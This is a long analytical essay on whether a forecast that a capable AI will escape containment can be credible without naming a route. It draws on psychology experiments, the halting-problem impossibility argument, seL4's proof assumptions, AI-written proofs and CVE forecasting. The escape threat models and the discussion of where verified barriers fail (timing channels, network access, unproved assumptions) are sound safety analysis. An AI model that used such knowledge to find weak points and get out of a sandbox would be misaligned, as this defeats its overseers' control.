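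The claim that a sufficiently capable system will get out of any barrier has the same problem as the password rule, since whenever a barrier holds, one can say the system wasn't sufficiently capable. According to Herley, when people rely on claims like this, a newly imagined attack can justify adding a precaution but no observation can justify dropping one, so precautions pile up and nobody has a systematic way to rank them.

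Herley's argument does not apply to a forecast that specifies the barrier, the system and the deadline. But it is still the most serious of the four reasons, because it bears on whether the prediction is true and not just on how useful it is. Naming a route would answer it, but the forecaster could also answer it more easily by naming some barriers he expects to hold and some he expects to fail, and explaining the difference, such as the amount of code in the barrier or the number of messages that pass through it.

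### What the forecaster can reply

One reply is that naming a route is pointless because the defenders will close it. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes in its review that the book presents the Sable story as just an example. Refuting the story would therefore barely weaken the forecast.

Whether that is right depends on how the probability is spread. In the earlier illustration with 200 independent routes, each with a 1 percent chance of working, closing one route lowers the chance of an escape from 86.6 to 86.5 percent, so the forecaster can reasonably leave the forecast almost unchanged. But closing 100 of them lowers it to 63 percent, and closing 190 lowers it to just under 10. If instead one route has a 60 percent chance of working and a hundred others have 0.1 percent each, closing the most likely route lowers the total from 64 percent to under 10. So the reply works against a critic who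 has ruled out one minor route among many. A forecaster whose estimate stays the same however many routes the defenders close is no longer reasoning from the number of routes, and is using the reply only to protect the claim.

Another reply is that people should expect to miss the route. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence could discover strategies that no human can currently anticipate. If so, a critic's failure to find a route is only weak evidence that none exists.

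A failed search for a route out of containment can be weak evidence and still count against the forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that a route exists, and a team then searches for one without success. If the team had only a 30 percent chance of finding an existing route, the forecaster should drop to about 74 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance, he should drop to about 29 percent. It is reasonable to give a failed search little weight when the searchers are much weaker than the system they are trying to anticipate, and people can investigate whether they are, for instance by planting a flaw and seeing whether the searchers find it. But searchers will also find nothing if there is no route, so their failure can never count in favour of the forecast, although it is easy to slip into talking as if it did ("we can't see how, which shows how far beyond us it will be").

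The forecaster can also point out that engineers allow for failures nobody has listed. Lift cables can carry several times the expected load, and builders usually add something to a quote for surprises. A sensible customer doesn't insist on a list of the surprises, but may ask how the builder chose the amount. If the builder's last twenty houses ran about 10 percent over budget, adding 10 percent is reasonable, but the fact that something always goes wrong wouldn't justify adding 900 percent. Similarly, experience with unlisted failures shows that the probability of one defeating containment should be above zero. To call that outcome "almost certain", the forecaster needs a record of how similar barriers have fared against similar attackers.

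One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay objects more broadly that there are good reasons to expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument should count even if today's models do nothing alarming. That is true, and a critic who rejects every such argument would also have to reject warnings that later prove correct. But the argument then has to be good enough without evidence from today's models. The forecaster also can't become more confident when today's models do misbehave, since he has said that their behaviour is weak evidence either way.

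### A route that somebody knows

In December 2026, people who had found a route withheld it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

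This example shows what people can rely on when they are told that a barrier is weak but not how. It is not a containment failure, because cryptography protects information and does not usually confine programs.

Others who had been briefed could vouch for the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was "new" and "valid" but would not identify the algorithms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's statement therefore adds a second government's judgement, but not a second discovery. The two companies did make separate discoveries, if they worked as separately as they say.

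The companies also acted on what they knew. They had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Moving faster is expensive, so it is good evidence that they believe their own claims. It is less clear how much outsiders can infer from it about the size of the problem. Britain's cybersecurity agency had heard about the same discovery but kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems are due to move by the end of 2030.

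The agency's reputation also made the warning more credible. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, wrote that the agency "does not make these sorts of statements lightly". But Schneier, a veteran writer on security, was at first surprised by the advice. He would have expected AI to be more of a danger to the replacement methods, because they are newer and experts have studied them less. The joint statement partly answers this by saying that the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the older methods' weaknesses. This partial mechanism tells readers which class of barrier should fail, which should hold, and why, without revealing the attack.

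Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that withholding the rest left the public to work from "breadcrumbs", and worries that panic will lead to rushed, costly upgrades that bring down important systems. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind the newer standards. Outside cryptographers could read that work and judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. Nobody outside could assess the secret findings in this way. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move to the new algorithms quickly.

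Someone who predicts an escape without knowing the route lacks most of what made the announcement believable. There is no discovery for others to confirm, and two forecasters who both lack a route do not corroborate each other as two discoverers do. A forecaster can still take a risk on the prediction, for example by betting on it, but this shows only that he is sincere. He may also have a reputation, but it should come from earlier forecasts of the same kind. Cryptographers who have broken many ciphers have earned some trust when they claim to have broken another. It is harder to say who has earned such trust for predictions about whether AI systems will get past barriers.

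He can still commit to claims about classes of barrier, as the companies did when they said which standards were unaffected. Computer security has failed many times and in many ways, so its history can be used to check how well such claims have worked.

### Three tests for the historical record

A failure is evidence that people can foresee failures without naming the route only if someone described that class of failure before any example appeared. The description must also have been narrow enough to exclude some failures. A person who wrote in 1970 that software would have flaws deserves no credit for each flaw found since. This test also addresses the complaint about hindsight, because it depends on what people wrote beforehand, not on what they later said they had meant. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), a philosophical paper, cites the computer scientist Fred Schneider's call for laws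 of security that "transcend specific technologies and attacks" and still apply in real settings. Such laws would make it possible to foresee a class of failures before any example appeared.

A forecast should also have included numbers or dates. Yudkowsky himself once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to Shariatmadari (2025) in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. The date makes the claim checkable, and the claim was wrong. Shariatmadari adds, fairly, that a serial doom-monger can still be right. One failed forecast about a different technology is weak evidence about containment, but a long run of dated forecasts, including both successes and failures, would be much stronger evidence.

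It also matters which barriers held. Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of citing facts when they support their thesis and retreating to pure reason when they don't. Anyone who collects famous escapes can unintentionally make the same mistake, because only the escapes make news. A fair count must also include the barriers that survived, how many attempts they survived and who made those attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. This is a reasonable way to learn from a barrier that holds, though it never proves the barrier secure. They also say that the weaknesses they found "have always existed". As far as the public knows, then, those systems had held against everyone who attacked them until researchers tried with better models.

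## Experiments on how people judge unnamed causes

A forecaster who names no route asks listeners to put a probability on causes that nobody has described, while a critic who wants a causal story asks to hear the causes first. Psychologists have tested how people handle both kinds of request and found that they make mistakes with each.

### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. Engineers use them for hazards like nuclear waste storage, where there are few accidents to count. In 1978 the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Fault Trees*, which tested whether people notice when branches are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the experiment's instructions and main figures.

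The participants were college students, and the tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six branches for named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for. The 93 students who saw this full tree attributed 7.8 of the 100 trips to "all other problems".

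Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students with the full tree had assigned 39 of the 100 delays to those three causes, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8. It rose only to 14. The students assigned most of the 39 delays to the causes still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. A further 26 students saw a tree without the battery, the fuel system and the engine, with similar results. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

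| Who saw the shortened tree | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students, no battery, fuel system or engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which is a little harsh. With the same branches removed, the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing delays into "all other problems", while the students moved only 16 percent. Some of that difference may be chance, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one. The mechanics still fell well short of moving all the missing delays, even though they had presumably dealt with faulty ignitions many times.

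The students' mistake was partly excusable. They were told that the list was probably incomplete, but also that the causes on it were "major", so they could reasonably infer that anything missing was minor. Some may also have counted a starting problem under "battery". People who read a company's list of ways its sandbox could fail are in a similar position, because they will tend to assume that it includes the important ones.

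The students also knew that the car had failed and only had to divide the blame among possible causes, whereas a containment forecaster has to estimate the chance of any failure. A second study reproduced the original result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail. So a short list of routes can make a barrier look safer than a long one would.

### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

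In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, since it includes the suspension. But Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report average estimates of 0.47 percent for the combination and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

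The same forecasters estimated a 0.22 percent chance of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and a 0.36 percent chance of such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a similar test, 245 Canadian students estimated a 2.2 percent chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1 percent chance of a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California.

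Nobody in these tests saw both versions of a question, so each person may have been consistent. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a danger that the other had overlooked. In that case, the estimate for the suspension alone was too low, because the forecasters who gave it had neglected an unnamed cause, as the students with the shortened tree did. The two estimates don't fit together, but the figures don't show which was wrong.

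A test on doctors rules out that explanation in at least some cases. The doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, from a list that included both an unlikely symptom and the same symptom combined with a likely one. Every doctor saw both options, so none had extra information. On average, they still ranked the combination as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone in 91 percent of answers.

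Adding a motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. Twenty-three percent ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. The share was 50 percent when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop the employee from talking to the police. In their experience, adding a motive tends to raise the estimate if the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely and does not come to mind at once. A good story about an AI system's escape would have all three features.

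Better wording can prevent many of these errors. Of 147 students, 65 percent gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fit each description, only 25 percent of another group made the error. The rate fell to 11 percent among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Someone assessing a sandbox could similarly ask in how many of 100 such sandboxes a system would get out by any route, and then in how many of those it would use a particular route.

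### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true and not its alternative B is

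judged probability = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

Brenner and Koehler explain that listing the possibilities a description covers, or "unpacking" it, gives it more support. For example, people find death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more likely than death from "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing.

Suppose a listener gives "it gets out" a support of 1 and "it stays in" a support of 3. The judged probability of escape is 1/4, or 25 percent. If a forecaster lists several routes and the support for "it gets out" doubles, the probability rises to 2/5, or 40 percent. If the defender then lists the alarms, the staff on duty and the missing network cable, and the support for "it stays in" doubles too, the probability falls back to 2/8, or 25 percent. None of these changes was justified unless the lists contained something new to the listener.

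The theory accounts well for the answers of the students whose tree lacked the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Treating the percentages from the full tree as amounts of support gives the battery, fuel system and engine a total of 53.3. "All other problems" then needs support of about 8.7 to get the 14 percent the students gave it, although the causes it now covered had 46.8 when the full tree listed most of them separately. The same calculation predicts 43 percent for the battery, 31 for the fuel system and 12 for the engine, which match the students' figures to the nearest percent. The theory fits the mechanics' answers less well, predicting 58 percent for the battery when they gave 48.

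Support theory is also consistent with the forecasters' answers about Poland, since a break in relations may have less support than a description that includes a reason for the break. The theory is less useful for predicting when a detailed story will seem more probable than its ending alone.

Experiments with other tasks have also produced the unpacking effect. In one, 32 men with experience of planning searches considered a fictional missing person. Some first went through five ways the person could have left the search area. They then gave a higher probability that the person had left than did men who had first gone through the possibilities inside the area. But listing only unlikely examples can leave an estimate unchanged or even lower it. Under a rival explanation, people follow the rules of probability, but random errors in memory distort their answers.

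### A list of routes or a single story

These results support the forecaster against a critic who lists the known routes, explains why each is closed and concludes that the system will stay contained. The critic has probably given too little weight to routes missing from the list, and the results for mechanics suggest that expertise only partly corrects this error.

These experiments also count against a forecaster who answers critics by telling a story. "An employee connects the sandbox to the office network for a demonstration, and the system gets out" may sound more likely than "the system gets out", though it must be less likely. Critics still have good reason to ask for a mechanism if they want to check the assumptions or decide what to fix. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They warn against relying mainly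 on scenarios to estimate probabilities, partly because people favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. An escape by any of 200 unlikely routes could happen in many unlikely ways, so a listener who judges it by the most convincing story may overestimate that route and underestimate the other 199.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

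In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that lists of possible explanations are usually incomplete. As Votsis summarises it in a review, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Physicists in 1850, for instance, accepted Newton's theory of gravity, and nobody had thought of general relativity, which would have fitted their evidence about equally well. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. By the same reasoning, people who list the ways out of a sandbox are probably missing some.

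Some of the best-known reversals in science don't support this argument. In *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, Frost-Arnold points out that Stanford cannot use cases in which somebody had already conceived the later theory. Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes round the Sun, so later astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had rejected that idea rather than failed to think of it. Similarly, when an attacker uses a flaw that somebody had reported and the owners had not bothered to fix, a longer list of flaws would not have helped the owners.

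The main objection to Stanford is that scientists now search more thoroughly. There are far more of them, and they can examine a wider range of theories, so past failures may exaggerate how much scientists miss today. Stanford replies that major changes in how science is organised have, if anything, made scientists more conservative about which theories they explore. That reply is less convincing for computer security, where finding a new way into a system can establish a researcher's reputation. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 give some support to both sides, since earlier searchers had missed them but a better search found them.

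*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that scientists may reasonably be more or less optimistic about their best theories, partly because it is unclear which fields Stanford's problem affects. It seems just as reasonable for people to differ about how far to trust a list of routes, at least until somebody measures how good the search was.

### How large the catch-all should be

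An incomplete list of causes can still cover nearly every case. A driver's list of reasons a car might not start probably leaves out mice chewing the wiring, but the missing reasons may account for only one failure in a thousand.

In the fault-tree experiments, the size of the students' error depended on which branches the researchers had removed. The students' figure for "all other problems" was about a third of what it should have been. If the researchers had removed only mischief, the right figure would have been 12.9, and even the students' original 7.8 would not have been far off. The researchers could calculate the error because they had the full tree. No such tree exists for a sandbox, so people can't tell whether tripling what they reserve for unlisted routes would be the right correction.

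An official American study of nuclear reactor safety had the same difficulty. In 1978 a committee that reviewed the study was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but added that "we cannot say by how much."

The experiments give a reason to distrust extreme confidence that a barrier will hold or that it will fail. In a study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, or about 99.9 percent confidence, they were right 81 percent of the time.

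A probability for the catch-all has to come from somewhere else, such as a count of past failures. In 1980 about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, though engineers did not usually calculate a failure probability for a new dam. They could have started from that rate without knowing how the next dam might fail, and raised it for a dam on poor ground.

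## What can be proved about containing a program

A forecast about a barrier can rest on counts of past failures or on mathematical proof. One well-known paper argues that nobody can contain a superintelligence. Other researchers have proved that a particular piece of software keeps programs apart. Both results are sound, and they don't conflict because they are about different things.

### A checker for every program

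The argument for impossibility starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards until it reaches the largest whole number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then does the opposite. The program would stop if the answer was "it runs forever" and run forever if the answer was "it stops", so either answer would be wrong.

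Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this to harmful programs:

1. Suppose a procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and write a new program that first runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T has no contact with the outside world. So the new program does harm if T finishes, and otherwise does none.
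4. Asking the procedure whether the new program is harmful therefore reveals whether T finishes.
5. This works for every T, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the procedure cannot exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

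The proof rules out a universal checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. This is much less than the paper's title suggests, partly because the paper defines containment as requiring a control procedure that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A sealed box that lets nothing out would fail this definition because it also stops harmless programs. The third step of the proof even assumes that T can run in complete isolation, at least in theory.

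A checker can also err on the safe side by approving only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. It will reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, provided that the proofs cover the right kind of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible and say that some small rate of error will always remain. All of those errors could be false alarms without contradicting their theorem.

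Busy beavers illustrate the difficulty. These are simple abstract machines that write the most symbols before stopping of any machine their size. No procedure can identify the busy beaver for every size. When the paper appeared, the record holder among machines with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and proved that the record could not be beaten. So people can sometimes solve a particular case of a problem that has no general solution, though these machines were tiny.

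This is also the main published criticism. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem (1953). That theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

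CSER adds that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing now that many AI agents write and run new code. CSER's comparison with people is a better reply. Anyone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, but this doesn't make human behaviour unpredictable in principle.

The theorem does not support the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, "We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines". It gives no probability that a given system will get out of a given box, and it applies just as well to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues say that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would have to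 be something specific to superintelligence, which the theorem does not provide.

### Proving the barrier instead

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property. Alfonseca and colleagues think it is useless here because it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They may well be right that nobody could verify a superintelligence, but the operators can try to verify the barrier, which may be small and simple even if the program inside is complicated.

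The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and which programs may use which memory. A microkernel does as little as possible beyond that. seL4 can also serve as a hypervisor.

seL4's developers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do. They proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, and that the specification has three security properties. According to seL4's list of known caveats, these are integrity (no program can write to memory without authority), confidentiality (no program can read memory without authority) and stronger isolation between correctly configured components. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common programming error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data.

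*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

The guarantee covers any program that runs on the kernel, including one much cleverer than the people who wrote the proof. While the assumptions hold, extra skill doesn't help a program break the guarantee, just as it doesn't help anyone beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. But the guarantee only rules out what a program might do "without authority". If people give a program a network connection, as they had in most of the incidents that the Coalition for Secure AI reviewed, the program can use it without violating any of the three properties.

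The project publishes its assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code are correct (the figure is for Arm processors).
- The hardware works as the mathematical model of it predicts.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and related features correctly.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
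- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory to be safe.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- The model includes every channel through which information could leak.

The project says that the last assumption is false, because the proof does not cover timing. Sison (2026) reports that some timing channels were impossible to close on the x86 and Arm processors in one study. But the proof of integrity doesn't use this assumption, which matters only for confidentiality. A forecaster therefore has good reason to think that a program on seL4 is much more likely to leak information than to take over the kernel.

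Whoever installs the system must also meet some of the conditions. The information-flow proof requires operators to disable device interrupts to the kernel, which Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, call a severe restriction for many users. If an operator leaves interrupts on for convenience, the proof does not apply to that system.

### Proofs written by AI

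Until recently, proofs were rare because they were expensive. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that he expected AI to change this. He explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, that did this for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every input up to a stated size, not only the ones a fuzz test has tried.

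According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 points at which the tests enter the libraries. They show that the compiled test programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all. But the proofs are fairly narrow, since they apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor (RISC-V), with a simplified model of Linux. The libraries may have other bugs. Claude also had to repair some of the code before it could prove anything about it.

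The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, though the seL4 team proved much more than that its code doesn't crash.

In November a team at Google published proofs about the software behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The checker verifies the proofs, but people still have to trust those 26,000 lines, which are about three times the length of the seL4 kernel.

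In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about such work but wants people to say which properties of a program they have verified instead of calling it "formally verified software". This is good advice for containment, since neither project proved that a program stays inside a boundary. Anthropic's proofs do remove some errors that an attacker might use, and if proofs keep getting cheaper, developers may be able to afford them for a whole hypervisor.

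### How a proof changes the forecast

If a proof is valid, a program can break the proved property only if at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier paper's summary that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". The forecaster and the critic can therefore argue about whether those assumptions hold.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of seven assumptions has a 2 percent chance of being false in a way that lets a program out. The chance of an escape is then at most 14 percent, whether or not the assumptions are independent. Shared causes therefore don't affect this limit as they affect calculations about routes and layers. A forecaster who puts the chance of escape at 50 percent must believe that the seven chances add up to at least 50 percent, so at least one must be above 7 percent.

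Someone who predicts that a capable system will defeat containment still doesn't have to name a route, or even say which of the proof's assumptions will fail. But they can no longer rely on the claim that a capable system will think of something, because capability helps only by letting the system find and exploit an assumption that is false.

The weak point of this calculation is that the list may be incomplete. A model of a processor can leave something out without anyone noticing, and the property proved may not be the one needed. Murray and van Oorschot report that even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. So the forecaster should add an eighth entry for assumptions nobody has written down. The car experiments suggest that most people would probably give this entry too low a probability.

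### Assumptions that have broken

The seL4 project provides the clearest case of a correct prediction that did not name the route. In November 2012 its researchers finished a proof about how information flows between programs. They warned that the proof did not rule out a covert channel through parts of the processor that the kernel never reads, and gave the example of someone adapting seL4 to a new processor and forgetting to clear some extra registers. Within a month Anna Lyons found a channel of this kind on the processor for which the team had already verified the kernel.

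This passes the test of describing a narrow class of failure before any example appeared. But the researchers gave no probability or date, and the flaw could at most have let one program signal to another, not take over the machine. The discovery led the team to use proofs to search for similar gaps.

Hardware has also broken the assumptions behind proofs. Proofs about software generally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in some memory chips, activity in one place can disturb nearby cells, an effect known as row hammer. The assumption "the hardware works correctly" technically covers this case, but it is so broad that it deserves little credit as a prediction.

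*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library. Its verified source produces about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, to which the developers' tools add 1,800 unverified lines. The developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, which are about 1 percent of the total. Someone who predicted in 2017 that the library's next bug would be outside the verified code would probably have been right, without knowing anything else about the bug.

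Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. Kobeissi disputed this in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). A fuller study, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification did not catch in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because a specification can contain a mistake that the running program does not. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, which suggests that they are not limited to one team.

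AI-written proofs can fail in the same way. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written by AI coding agents that passed every required proof and still had defects. In one case, the specification used a fixed number that was right for the smallest version of an encryption method but wrong for the larger ones. The agent proved that its code matched the specification, and only tests on the larger versions exposed the error.

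A similar mistake in a sandbox could be more serious. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that developers who put a trust boundary in the wrong place can still prove the software correct. It also warns that an organisation with a deadline may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds.

Verification tools are programs, so they can have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that testing uncovered fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, and that these were fixed. The seL4 project considers an error in its main proof checker very unlikely, and says that anyone worried about the proof should worry about its assumptions instead.

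So one can reasonably predict that some assumption behind a large proof will turn out to be false, and that the error will be in the unverified code, the specification or the model of the hardware. Murray and van Oorschot call it naive to expect every assumption to hold in a large project. But most of these faults were in cryptographic libraries, and many had nothing to do with confining a program. We also can't tell how common such faults are, because people report the ones they find but seldom say how many verified systems they examined without finding any.

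A forecaster who knows that some assumption in a proof is false still needs to know how often a false assumption gives a program a way out in order to estimate the probability of escape. Murray and van Oorschot expect a proof to keep some of its value when one assumption fails, but they doubt that anyone can yet measure how much.

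## Counting flaws that have not been found

Every year, forecasters predict how many new software flaws will become public, without knowing what any of the flaws will be. These aggregate predictions were fairly accurate until 2026.

The forecasters count entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that numbers each known flaw. The best-known forecasts come from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of people who deal with computer break-ins.

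### Forecasting a year's flaws

Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, describe an early method. Éireann Leverett now leads FIRST's forecasting team. The method treats the list as a queue, because a flaw usually gets its number some time before the public can read the entry. Half of the entries waited less than 52 days, but a few waited for years. The forecast is roughly

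flaws published = (flaws already waiting + flaws expected to arrive) × share published within the period

If 6,000 flaws are waiting, another 20,000 will probably arrive this year, and 80 percent of entries come out within the year, the forecast is 26,000 × 0.8 = 20,800.

In tests on data from 2018 to 2020, the best models' forecasts a year ahead came within 3 percent of the true figure on average. Yearly totals were easier to predict than monthly ones because people publish entries in batches, with 243 on one day in autumn 2020 and none on some other days.

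The forecasts succeed partly because some of the flaws they count have already been found and are in the queue for publication. But most of the flaws published in a year join the queue during that year, and the forecasters have to estimate their number from past trends.

The insurer Coalition predicted 34,888 new CVE entries for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *CVE count set to rise by 25% in 2024*. The actual count was 40,304, up from 29,772 in 2023, according to stack.watch's *2024 Security Vulnerability Report*. FIRST (2025) predicted 45,505 for 2025, with a range of 41,000 to 50,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives the website CVE.ICU's count for 2025 as 48,150, which is within that range. FIRST (2026) published a median forecast of 59,427 for 2026.

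A forecast is only useful if it beats an easy guess, so the last column of the table shows the error from assuming that each year would be the same as the year before.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual | Forecast too low by | "Same as last year" too low by |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | Coalition | 34,888 | 40,304 | 13% | 26% |
| 2025 | FIRST | 45,505 | 48,150 | 5% | 16% |
| 2026 | FIRST | 59,427 | 97,664 by 14 November | at least 39% | at least 51% |

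The counts for 2025 and 2026 both come from CVE.ICU. Other sites count slightly differently.

Coalition's error for 2024 was about half as large as the easy guess's, and FIRST's error for 2025 was about a third as large as the guess's. Those results are respectable, since the forecasters could not name any of the flaws. FIRST's forecast for 2026 was only a little better than the guess. All three forecasts were too low.

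### What happened in 2026

The 2026 forecast went wrong gradually. At the end of April, the count of new entries since January was only about 2 percent above a third of FIRST's published median for the year (20,293 against 19,809). Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, reported that count but put it 46 percent above FIRST's forecast, using monthly figures that add up to only 43,757 for the year.

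Gamblin thought the growth came mostly from record-keeping. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had published 3,528 more entries than in the same months of 2025, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. Flaws found by AI were still less than 1 percent of the total. His projection of 65,632 entries for the year assumed that the pattern would hold, which it didn't.

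Google's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). In late September the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported more than 67,000 so far that year and a projection of 96,000 by the end of December. CVE.ICU's count had passed 96,000 by mid-November. On 18 November, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the total had passed 100,000.

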